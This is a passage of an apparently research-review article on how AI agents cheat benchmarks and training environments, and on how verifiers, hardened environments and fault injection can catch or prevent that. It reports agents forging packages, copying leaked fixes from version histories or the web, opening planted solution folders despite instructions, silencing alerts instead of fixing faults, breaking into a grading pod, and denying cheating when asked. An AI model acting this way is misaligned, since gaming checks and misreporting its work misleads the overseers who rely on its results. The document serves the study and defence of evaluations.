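These are small samples from two impossible projects. Matter also judged runs by whether the tests passed, so it counted a stand-in the agent disclosed the same as one it concealed. Programmers often write stand-ins for packages they cannot get, which is not dishonest if they do it openly. The reward is wrong whether or not the agent disclosed the stand-in, but the counts cannot show how often the agents were deceptive.

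Leading models also forge packages in ordinary benchmarks. After Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, some agents fabricated packages they wanted but could no longer download. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and the open model Inkling did it too. The forgeries passed when the tests ran in the agent's own workspace. They failed when Dan and colleagues ran the tests on a fresh copy of the project with the agent's code changes applied, because those changes did not include the forged files.

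### Repositories that contain the fix

Benchmarks made from real bugs can contain an unintended shortcut. Developers build these benchmarks from a project as it stood before someone fixed the bug. If they restore the old files but leave the version history intact, that history may still include the fix. An honest solution does not need the later history, so a lower score after deleting it suggests that the agent was relying on the leaked fix.

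*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports the effect of deleting the history from SWE-Bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a similar experiment at Cursor, the coding tool company, but that experiment removed the history and restricted web access at the same time.

| Model | Removed | Drop in score on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
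| Claude Opus 4.6 | History | 6.9 points (57.5% to 50.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | History | 3.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | History | 3.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | History and web | Under 1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | History and web | 14.1 points (87.1% to 73.0%) |
| Composer 2.5 | History and web | 20.7 points (74.7% to 54.0%) |

The two results for Opus 4.6 conflict, even though Jain closed off more. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and identical runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points, so the smaller drops are weak evidence. The drops for Opus 4.8 Max and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, are too large to explain that way.

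Most of the copying came from the web. Jain had another model read 731 runs by Opus 4.8 Max. The agent had found the official fix online in 57% of them and in the project's history in 9%.

Copying is much more common than the fall in scores suggests. Jain's auditor classified 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes as copied, which is about 55% of all tasks, yet closing the leaks lowered the score by only 14.1 points. If the auditor was right, the model could fix roughly three quarters of those bugs unaided. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in another leading model, which had copied solutions from GitHub in 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. A copied solution is therefore poor evidence that the agent couldn't solve the task itself, although the original score could not have shown that it could.

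Dan and colleagues then deleted the history, blocked network access, and repaired or removed the flawed tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. But the projects and their fixes were public before these models were trained, so the models may have memorized some of the answers.

Leaks also affect training. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a model in training at the company Poolside whose SWE-Bench Pro score jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no such jump on other benchmarks. The model had learned to search the version history for the solution. Fixing the leak exposed other kinds of reward hacking. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) also describes a model searching the version history, in an experiment that trained Qwen3-32B in uncleaned environments.

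Agents keep searching for an existing fix even when none is available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui had deleted the later version history and blocked the network, and the agents could read files but not change them. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, first in the version history, then in the history's internal storage, and finally across the rest of the disk.

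Gui thinks the models learned this habit from training environments that leaked answers. Poolside's experience makes that plausible, but Gui did not compare models trained with and without leaks. Gui also selected the tasks for their difficulty, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents search during routine work.

### Shortcuts that record their own use

Natural leaks are hard to measure because someone has to decide whether each search was legitimate. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant the shortcuts themselves and detect their use with a program. They start with an ordinary environment and put a *wrapper* around it, which is a layer of software that every action has to pass through. The wrapper gives the agent some extra actions, such as opening files in a simulated folder, and leaves the reward unchanged. For each planted shortcut,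 the designer writes a function

*h*(observation, action) = 1 if the action uses the shortcut, and 0 otherwise.

Detection is deterministic and uses no language model as a judge, so the same action in the same situation always gets the same verdict. A trajectory is a series of games in which the agent keeps its memory from one game to the next. The *hack rate* is the share of trajectories in which *h* equals 1 at least once.

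Roth, Samanta and colleagues applied this to 21 text-based games. Some contained a hidden file with the solution, and others had a deliberate bug in the game's code. In two-player games, the agent could find its opponent's instructions or insert text into them. The average hack rate over the four shortcuts ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but a model's rate could vary widely between shortcuts. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of trajectories. GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% and read its opponent's instructions in 60%.

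Models that hacked once almost always hacked again in later games of the same trajectory, a pattern the paper calls "addictive". A simpler explanation is that the first hack had revealed where to find the answer.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni applied the method to the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. A script gives each task an "admin" folder that contains the reference solution and the tests. A file watcher logs every time the agent reads or writes these files. The researchers ran five agents with five versions of the instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which the watcher recorded access.

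| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any "hacking vulnerability" | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid using any leaked information | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not open solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read the folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

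The general warning roughly halved the rate for every model except Gemini, whose apparent increase could be due to chance. The specific prohibitions worked much better, but designers can only forbid shortcuts they know about. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni therefore regard the general warning as the most realistic condition.

The top row is the hardest to interpret. The researchers say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. Without an added instruction, an agent had no explicit reason to think the folder was off limits. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The bottom row is better evidence of misconduct because the agent disobeyed a clear instruction.

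The watcher also cannot tell whether the agent's reward depended on what it read. An experimenter could find out by comparing the agent's success rate with and without the folder, or by planting a harmless but distinctive quirk in the reference solution and looking for it in the agent's solution.

### Closing shortcuts without losing honest work

Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* stopped the cheating but also hurt honest performance. Thaman (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that other protections need not reduce honest performance. The benchmark's tasks include cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up programs. The shortcuts in these tasks imitate weaknesses common in published benchmarks, such as storing the grading files next to the agent's input or checking only the format of a report.

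Thaman compared this ordinary environment with a hardened one that randomised intermediate results, checked every step, protected the grading files and limited which files the agent could read. Averaged over 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%. Task success fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

Success here means that the agent's output matched a fresh calculation on hidden data, done outside the agent's reach. A run can therefore be correct and still contain an exploit. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was asked to extract certain entries from a large log, but it found a precomputed list among the grader's files and copied it. When Thaman removed those files, o3 did the work itself. Only a few runs in a hundred involved exploits before hardening, so hardening could not have greatly reduced the number of successes even if all of those agents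 had then failed. The result shows that the protections did not obstruct honest work, but not that the agents became less inclined to cheat, since most of the opportunities had gone.

All 13 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, used exploits more often on harder versions of the tasks. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also saw more use of the planted folder on harder tasks, whereas models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated more on easier ones. The results probably differ because a shortcut saves more effort when the honest solution takes longer, but an impossible task has no honest solution, so extra difficulty only makes cheating harder.

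### Cheating rates on unaltered tasks

Researchers can also read agents' traces without changing the tasks. Jain's *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) used panels of language models to audit three open models on two software benchmarks, and found widespread copying from version histories, public code and the models' memory of their training data. Telling the agents to construct original solutions greatly reduced the copying and barely changed how many problems they solved. The panels agreed with human reviewers 87.8% of the time.

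Audits can catch shortcuts nobody thought to plant, but their accuracy depends on the judge. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting cheating on programming problems. A language-model judge worked very well in clear cases, and hidden extra tests added little.

The methods rank models differently. The four newer models that passed 78–100% of the impossible tasks cheated on at most 2% of the problems in *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 opened the planted folder most often of the four but passed the fewest impossible tasks.

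In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

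GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between Astra and the Claude models, but not the much higher rates of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

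A model with a low average can also still cheat sometimes. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

### Accidental triggers and recognisable tests

An honest agent can set off a detector by accident. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and found three doubtful, because the agent had listed a folder's contents without using anything in it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, any read triggers the watcher, so a routine search through every file in the working directory could set it off. Half of the first recorded accesses came in the first quarter of a run, when agents are usually still looking around. This suggests that some agents found the folder while exploring rather than turning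 to it as a last resort.

The agent's next step is more informative. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "accidentally read a test file", then used a value from that file in its answer.

Gui's categories have a similar problem. They class a search of the installed software as the most serious kind of cheating, but one of the 20 tasks was to repair a faulty build, which normally involves checking what is installed. Gui acknowledges this. The build repair was the only task on which Claude Opus 4.8 triggered a flag.

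An agent can pass an impossible task without cheating if it never saw the altered tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, few passes remained, and most of those seemed to come from code the agent had written to handle unexpected requirements.

Planted bait may also look artificial. Real projects seldom include a folder of model answers, so an agent might avoid the folder as an obvious trap, or open it because it assumes someone provided it for use. Matter rebuilt two of the impossible projects to look more realistic after an agent remarked that one seemed to be only a test setup.

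When agents recognise a test, they sometimes search harder for the answer. In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the project's files, then went looking for it. In a run Jain describes, an agent could not reproduce a bug from 2019 because the installed version of the program was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution. A model could also behave better when it suspects a test, which would make its measured rate too low. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger.

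If a model rarely looks up fixes in a sealed environment, that is little assurance that it won't do so with web access. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer habitually look up fixes, as earlier ones did, because Opus 4.8 hardly searched at all in tests where agents had no internet connection and could not edit files. In Jain's tests, where agents had web access and a working copy of the project, the same model at its highest effort setting copied fixes from the web in more than half of its runs.

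## Changing records and breaking services in business software and cloud systems

A coding agent usually works on its own copy of a project, so the files change only when the agent changes them, and the experimenter can discard the copy afterwards. The shop's order database is shared, so a colleague may refund order 1042 or a manager may lower the refund limit while the agent is reading the order. The agent's own changes also stay in the database, so a mistake in one episode can affect the next. A payment request can time out, leaving the agent unsure whether the money was sent, and if it was, the shop may not be able to get it back.

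Changes to a shared database during a run can make the verifier's verdict wrong, a problem that does not arise in a game. Suppose the verifier compares the final database with a correct version prepared before the run. If a manager lowers the payment limit halfway through, the verifier accepts an agent that pays the old amount and rejects one that notices the change and pays less. To score such a run, the experimenter needs to know what changed, when, and what the agent could have seen.

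### Records that change after the agent has read them

*EnvOS* tests agents in a simulated workplace with email, a calendar, a clinic's booking site and an insurance system. In the clinic task, the agent has to find and book a session that fits the calendar. Once the site has shown the agent a session's location, the agent's next booking request causes the database to move the session, without an announcement. In the insurance task, a policy's limit changes after the agent has read it. The right amount to approve is

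approved amount = min(amount claimed − deductible, current limit)

For a $900 claim with a $100 deductible, cutting the limit from $1,000 to $600 lowers the correct answer from $800 to $600. In both tasks, the agent can reopen the original page and find the new value.

If the agent fails, the fault may lie in the experiment. *EnvOS* therefore separates two requirements:

- *Intervention validity* means that the intended change occurred, at the intended moment and without side effects, and that the task remained solvable. If the session moved before the agent saw its first location, the agent never had outdated information.
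- *Evaluation validity* means that the agent received the information it was supposed to receive, and that saved evidence supports the verdict. A log showing that the server sent a page does not prove that the page reached the model.

Before testing any model, the researchers run scripts on each task. A script that follows a correct route must complete the task, and scripts with deliberate weaknesses, such as relying on the old value, must fail. The grader must also reject damaged records and accept sound ones. If any check cannot run, the task is not used. After each run, the researchers decide whether the episode was valid before they check whether the agent succeeded. They can replace a run if the model's provider failed, but if the agent runs out of actions, it has failed the task.

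In the main experiment, the record changed in every run. The researchers varied what the agent saw just before its final decision.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the record | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
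| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

In 13 of the clinic sessions, Opus 5 booked correctly when it saw the current location but not when it saw the reminder. There were no sessions where the reverse was true. This difference remains significant after correction for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.003). Sonnet's improvement is significant before the correction (p = 0.008) but not after it (p = 0.08), and Gemini's is not significant before or after.

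Opus 5 looked up the insurance policy again in all ten runs without extra information, but in the clinic task it followed the reminder's link in only one of 16 runs. This may be because the insurance instructions refer to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions have no such wording. It seems harsh to blame an agent for not rechecking a location it had just read and had no reason to doubt. The clinic result is better evidence about the booking site than about the agent, since the site could prevent the error by showing the current location on the confirmation page.

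The experiment has no matched runs in which nothing changed and the agent saw nothing extra, so it cannot measure how much the change itself lowered success. However, Opus 5's 15 successes with the current location show that it could otherwise do the clinic task.

The researchers also tested their grading by corrupting saved episodes. A language model that had seen only the rules and the record format designed one set of 26 corruptions, and the grading accepted none of them as clean. In a harder test, another model designed the cases and wrote the program that produced them. The grading caught 25 of 39 corruptions, while a simple check of the logs caught 4. The grading also accepted 12 corruptions as clean and rejected 3 of 16 sound episodes. The researchers dispute 19 of the expected verdicts in this set but did not change the counts. Some of the corruptions imitate a broken experiment,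 such as a change that came too early, so the 12 misses are not an estimate of how often an agent could earn a false success.

Building the system exposed 11 defects in the tests or the grading. Seven were found only after the faulty code had scored a model's run.

### Replies that do not reveal what happened

*AGIBenchmark* gives every model the same 24 tasks under two matched conditions. In the baseline, the information is correct from the start. In the correction condition, one fact starts out of date, and a notice corrects it when the agent first uses it. For example, a conference moves forward by a day, or a goods receipt now lists rejected items. The final task is the same in both conditions, so the same scorer applies. For each task, the researchers confirmed that a solution based on the old fact fails, since otherwise an agent could ignore the notice and still pass.

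Across 15 models, 52 of the 360 pairs of runs went from success to failure after a correction, and 20 went the other way. The researchers ran each condition only once, so some of the 52 would probably have failed anyway. By accident, eight episodes ran twice on machines with different graphics drivers, and all eight pairs diverged despite the same random seed, which suggests that the results can be unstable. In five of the pairs, either the score changed or only one run received the correction.

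In the third condition, described earlier, the first attempt at an action such as a refund returns an unclear status like "pending". This condition covers 12 of the tasks. The agent sees the same text in both hidden versions, down to the request number. Every task includes a legitimate way to find out whether the action took effect, such as listing the refunds on the order.

Even the two strongest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, completed only 12 and 11 of 24 runs with the unclear status, although each completed 11 of these 12 tasks in the baseline. All 15 models had open weights and ran on a single workstation or graphics card, so leading commercial models may do better.

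The researchers later classified what agents did after the unclear reply:

| First successful follow-up | Runs | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the affected record | 63 | not listed here |
| Repeated the action | 12 | not listed here |
| Neither, and the action had taken effect | 119 | 52 |
| Neither, and the action had not taken effect | 116 | 0 |

Agents that did neither still submitted the task as finished in 214 of 235 runs. Skipping the check did no harm in many of the runs where the action had gone through, but always led to failure where it had not. If the shop's payment service completes nearly every "pending" refund, ordinary practice episodes will reward agents that never check, even with a perfect verifier. Training has to include enough failed payments that checking increases the agent's reward.

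*AGIBenchmark* also scores whether an agent broke any rules while working, for example by issuing two refunds. An agent can get a perfect score on this measure by doing nothing. One small model got a perfect score while completing no baseline tasks, mostly because the software running it could not read the format of some of its tool calls.

### Cloud systems where the fault is the task

Large online services consist of many small programs running on a cluster of computers. Kubernetes, the usual software for managing them, runs each program in a unit called a *pod* and restarts pods that crash. Site reliability engineering is the work of keeping such a service running. To test an agent at it, the experimenter breaks a running service and asks the agent to repair it. An agent that does nothing should fail, and the verifier has to distinguish a repaired service from one whose symptoms have stopped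 but whose fault remains.

AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research, was one of the first benchmarks of this kind. *RIVA* (2026) says it sets up a cloud application, sends it simulated traffic, injects faults and tests whether agents can detect, locate, diagnose and repair them. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, while the ITBench benchmark accepts one when the alert clears.

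An agent can satisfy the second rule by suppressing a symptom. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *SREGym* that a loop that kept restarting pods passed 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defects. In both benchmarks, the fault injector also ran in a recognisable pod, so an agent could find it and switch it off.

One way to avoid the problem is to test only diagnosis. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays saved snapshots of 754 incidents, which makes the results easy to reproduce. But the agent has no running system to repair, so the benchmark cannot test whether a repair would work.

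Clark and colleagues also used a live system, but with different faults. Their benchmark plants defects that an agent can correct, such as a wrong network port, because the only real remedy for an injector that keeps killing pods is to stop the injector. It hides the injector from the agent and checks the state of the system, including whether users' requests succeed, instead of relying on alerts. Agents repaired between 40% and 79% of the 90 problems.

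Between 22% and 62% of repairs succeeded even when the agent's diagnosis was wrong. These may be real successes, because restarting a program or undoing a recent change can restore a service without anyone knowing the cause. But a wrong diagnosis makes it more important to check that the repair lasts.

Clark and colleagues also added brief, unrelated disturbances. This is a neutral change because the original defect still has the same solution. Correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 11 percentage points. Repairs fell by 17 points for one agent, and by less than 2 points or not at all for the other three. Agents tended to pursue the first anomaly they found, but often corrected themselves when the failure persisted.

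### Checking that a repair lasts

Fu and colleagues require a repair to pass two gates. The outcome gate measures errors, delays and completed requests for three minutes after the agent finishes, while traffic continues. The safety gate restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the repair is still in place. It also checks that the agent left protected data intact and changed only permitted settings. For each of the 20 tasks, a known repair has to pass and an agent that does nothing has to fail.

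The second gate made a large difference. Of 3,000 runs by ten agents, 2,129 passed the outcome gate, but only 1,139 passed both. Checking only whether the service had recovered would have given a success rate of 71% instead of 38%. (The paper's various counts of failures do not quite agree, so these figures may be slightly off.)

Not all of the other 990 runs were bad repairs. The agents could not see the checks, and some may have found a reasonable solution that used a setting the designers had not permitted. Testing the checks with a known repair cannot reveal this kind of false negative, but the fresh agent that Zeng and colleagues used to test their verifiers might, because it can solve the task in its own way.

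Fu and colleagues also built an impossible version of one task, in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had solved the problem, and the outcome checks rejected all 11. From the agents' records, these appear to have been honest mistakes, since each agent had made a test entry in the database that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. A verifier that checked only once could have made the same error.

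Asking language models to identify cheating gave much less consistent results. On the same 2,272 runs, GPT-6 Astra flagged 68% as suspicious or worse and Claude Opus 5 flagged 15%. Fu and colleagues did not establish which model was more accurate.

In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent must look after a service for 90 minutes while about 60 faults arrive and overlap. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removes it. The agent gets credit for a repair only if it acts before the fault is removed and the service stays healthy until then. Without this rule, an idle agent could get credit for the benchmark's own cleanup.

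An agent earns one third of the credit for a fault by grouping its alerts correctly, one third by locating the cause and one third by repairing it. Each stage counts only if the agent has completed the earlier ones. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, yet no method repaired more than 2.4% of faults. One method scored 25.6 without locating or repairing anything. For a team that wants a working service, the repair rate therefore matters more than the total score.

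The low repair rate partly reflects the time limit. The agents could act only every two minutes, and in one case an agent chose the right fix about two minutes before the fault disappeared, too late for the fix to take effect. With only five faults in a run, one agent handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish, compared with none in the full test.

Tian and colleagues also compared the harm to users during agent runs with the harm during an idle run, in which no agent acted. Harm ranged from 77% to 151% of the idle level, so some agents apparently made matters worse. They did not repeat the idle runs to measure normal variation, so small differences from 100% are hard to interpret.

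### A procedure for testing an agent on real software

A team can combine these methods to test its own agent. The shop might proceed as follows.

1. **Build a copy that can be reset.** Fill it with invented customers and connect it to a test payment account, so that no message or money can leave. Replay a recorded run and confirm that every response matches. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiments support the replay check, because their restored simulations differed from the originals in ways that success rates did not reveal. Isolation also has some evidence behind it. In an early version of one of Fu and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 broke into the pod that did the grading. How closely the copy must resemble the real shop is a matter of judgment.

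2. **Write down what real completion means.** For order 1042, that is one payment of the right amount to the right account, a truthful message to the customer and no other changes. The evidence for listing forbidden changes is strong, since the confirmed gaps in AppWorld's and WorkArena's verifiers all involved extra changes. Someone who knows the business has to decide which changes matter.

3. **Run a known-good solution and an idle agent.** The verifier should accept the first and reject the second, unless the correct response is to leave the database alone. Add at least one good solution that takes a different route. Published audits support all of these checks, but the number of solutions to try is a judgment.

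4. **Read the result independently.** Query the payment records through a read-only account, without using the agent's tools or the verifier's code. Bellibatlu and colleagues found tools that reported writes they had never made, so a confirmation message is not enough. For a service that can fail again, wait, restart it and check a second time. Fu and colleagues' results support the second check, though their three-minute wait is not a general standard.

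5. **Repeat clean runs alongside the altered ones.** Use the same tasks, model version, instructions and machines, and alternate between the two kinds of run so that a gradual change in the service affects both equally. Studies of random variation justify repeating the runs. Alternating them is ordinary experimental practice, and the number of repeats depends on how small an effect the team needs to detect.

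6. **Make neutral changes.** Shuffle the order list, or edit an unrelated order while the agent is working. Run the known-good solution again to confirm that it still succeeds. *EnvOS* used unrelated edits of this kind as controls, but a team has to choose changes that resemble what happens in its own software.

7. **Make breaking changes and test recovery.** Cancel a completed payment to test the verifier. To test the agent, lower the refund limit after it has read the policy, suppress a payment behind a success message as SSCBench does with bookings, or return "pending" in both hidden versions. The agent can still complete the task correctly after these last changes, so the team should recompute the right answer rather than expect every run to fail. Published experiments support each type of test. They do not show how often each fault occurs in a particular shop.

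8. **Decide whether each run was valid before scoring it.** Log when the change occurred and what reached the agent. Then compare the verifier with the independent reading and have a person examine every disagreement, along with a random sample of agreements. The order of these steps follows *EnvOS*. The sample is a precaution against errors that both checks share, and its size is a judgment.

A small first test might use 20 tasks, each with three clean runs, three runs with a neutral change and three with a recoverable fault. These 180 runs could expose a common failure but would not give a precise error rate. The team should also keep some changes out of any later training, so that it can test whether the agent has learned to handle more than the faults it practised on.

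### What to leave alone in production

All the experiments above used test systems, so they provide little guidance on how much a team can safely break while real customers are using a service. The closest published safeguard comes from Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, who designed a repair agent that can undo its own actions. It records the state of the system, runs at most 20 commands and then measures severity:

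severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × lost capacity

The positive weights *w* set how much each problem counts. If severity has risen, the agent restores the recorded state. It also refuses commands it cannot reverse, or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

This limits lasting damage but not temporary harm. In one example, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11. Chen and colleagues treat the temporary rise as hidden because other agents do not see it, but customers would still experience it. The formula also counts alerts, so silencing one can look like an improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a system's state may not reverse its interactions with the outside world. For example, changing order 1042 back to "delivered" will not reverse a payment or recall an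 email.

A sensible rule, though one based on judgment, is to make breaking changes only in the copy. In production, the team can use invented orders belonging to staff, with a low spending limit and a person ready to stop the agent. The team should not suppress a real customer's refund or disable the payment service to see how the agent responds. It can still look for false positives in production by taking a random sample of refunds that the verifier accepted and checking them against the payment company's records.

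## Faults in tools and rewards during training

A developer can also perturb the environment during training, and the agent's behavior then adapts to the change. Suppose the shop trains its agent on practice refunds. If the payment tool sometimes times out but the script judges every refund correctly, the agent has to complete refunds despite the timeouts to earn its reward. A script that accepts some bad refunds lets the agent earn its reward without doing the task, even when all the tools work.

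### Adding tool faults to practice episodes

The simplest method gives every tool call the same chance of failing. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, did this on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The agent has six search tools and must plan a trip that fits a budget, the traveller's preferences and common sense. During training, any call could return a tool-unavailable error, with a probability that ranged from 0% to 10% across runs.

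In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) based their faults on real failures. They ran agents on nine public benchmarks, logged 177,700 tool returns and found 24,510 errors, which they sorted into eight families. Unavailable servers were the largest family (33.6%), followed by refused permissions (17.9%) and timeouts (14.7%). They then built 557 simulated services with databases and working tools, and replaced 20% of tool returns with errors. They weighted the eight families equally so that agents would also practise on rare errors, such as dropped connections, which were only 0.3% of those logged.

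*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses nine kinds of fault in simulated customer service. Six are loud, such as timeouts and rate limits, and the tool does not carry out the call. In the three silent kinds, the call goes through, but the agent sees a partial, outdated or false result. Each call has a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five faults per episode and two in a row on the same tool.

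In this design, a call that times out has never gone through, so the agent can always repeat it safely. An agent with the same habit could pay a customer twice when using a real payment service, where a call may go through even though it times out.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to make tool results fail, cut them short, or add misleading or irrelevant content to them. The model also makes the simulated customer vague, inconsistent or long-winded. Their method, NoisyAgent, starts without these faults and makes them harder and more frequent whenever the agent's success rate with faults comes within 5 points of its rate without them.

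NoisyAgent and Agent-Reflex both mix attempts with and without faults, but they compare the rewards differently. Suppose the agent attempts a refund eight times. All six attempts with working tools succeed, and both attempts with faults fail. Agent-Reflex would put all eight in one group, as GRPO normally does. The average reward is 0.75 and each failed attempt is 1.7 standard deviations below it, so training discourages everything the agent did in those attempts, including sensible retries. NoisyAgent compares attempts with faults only with each other. Since both failed, neither changes the policy. If one had succeeded, training would have reinforced what the agent did differently in that attempt.

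### Keeping the task solvable

A fault should normally leave an honest way to finish the task. Otherwise, only false positives can earn full reward, and training can teach the agent to fool the verifier. Dong and colleagues therefore kept a faulted task only if it had a recovery that a program could verify. Chen, Cai and colleagues changed how the customer talks while keeping the customer's goal the same.

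When faults are random, an agent can also earn reward for the wrong response by luck. It may look robust after blindly repeating a failed call because the fault cleared, or look foolish after sensibly trying another tool because that tool failed too. Bench2Robust reduces this problem by fixing in advance what each episode requires. In the first scenario, the original tool remains usable, so the agent can retry. In the second, the program blocks one tool for the whole episode, and the agent must switch to an equivalent one. In the third, the program blocks every route, and the agent should stop and hand the case to a person.

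However, the reward does not train the agent to stop. Completing a task earns up to 1. If the agent does not complete the task, it earns up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of the required actions it performed. An agent that performed half of them earns 0.15 whether it then admits that it could not complete the task or tells the customer that everything is settled.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues left out a bonus for stopping because it might teach agents to give up too soon. The concern is reasonable. If a third of the episodes were impossible and stopping in them earned the full reward of 1, an agent that always stopped would average 0.33. An agent that never stopped and solved 26% of the solvable episodes would average 0.17, ignoring partial credit.

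### What practice with faulty tools improved

The four studies measured different outcomes, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Study | Faults in training | Outcome measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Up to 10% of calls | Trips that meet every requirement, with working tools | Stable up to 5%, worse at 10% |
| Dong and colleagues | In a quarter of attempts | Tasks completed without the agent being thrown off course | 29.1%, against 12.3% before training |
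| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues | Up to 40% of calls, mixed with fault-free attempts | Tasks passed with faults | 26.4%, against 20.1% before training |
| Chen, Cai and colleagues | In up to half of attempts | Delivery tasks passed with faults | 21.5%, against 16.0% after training without faults |

Wu and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters tolerated errors in up to 5% of tool calls. At 10%, it learned more slowly and ended with a clearly lower success rate. Longer tasks are more likely to include an error. The example runs that prepared the models for this training averaged 9.2 tool calls. An episode of that length has a 38% chance of at least one error at the 5% rate and a 62% chance at the 10% rate.

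Wu and colleagues think that frequent errors left too few successful episodes to learn from. They tested the agents with working tools, so the results show how much the errors in training hurt performance, but not whether the agents learned to handle them.

An experiment with NoisyAgent may explain why other methods can use much higher fault rates. On delivery tasks with faults, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 11.75% of the time before training and 21.50% after training with the full method. When every practice attempt had faults, it reached 13.25%, below the 16.00% from training with no faults. Its success rate with working tools was also lower (14.75%, against 21.25%). The fault-free attempts probably supply successes that the agent needs in order to learn. Wu and colleagues' agents had such attempts only by chance.

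Training with NoisyAgent also reduced the agent's tool calls in retail tasks with faults from 13.9 to 11.4 per episode, but more than doubled the length of its responses. Chen, Cai and colleagues interpret the longer responses as clearer communication. The training reward came from a language model, which may have given longer responses higher scores. But an agent trained without faults wrote only slightly more than it had before training, so the reward is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

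In Bench2Robust, training raised the pass rate with faults by 6.3 points and left the pass rate with working tools at about 64%. Written notes helped more, raising the untrained agent's pass rate from 20.1% to 36.9%. The notes listed alternative tools, rules for recovery, and how often episodes had recovered from each kind of error. A program updated these figures after each test episode according to whether the agent had passed. This requires a verifier, which a working shop might not have. Training and notes together gave a pass rate of 40.8%. Each trained model comes from a single training run, so part of the gain from training could be luck.

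Agent-Reflex combines practice on faults with 54,000 example runs and 1,170 written lessons from comparisons of successful and failed runs. Dong and colleagues tested the contribution of several components by removing them one at a time, but they did not remove the faults. Among tool faults, the agent showed its clearest advantages on misleading and incomplete results, although the faults in its training were all explicit errors. This suggests that it learned something more general than how to handle familiar error messages.

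### Better recovery or fewer shortcuts?

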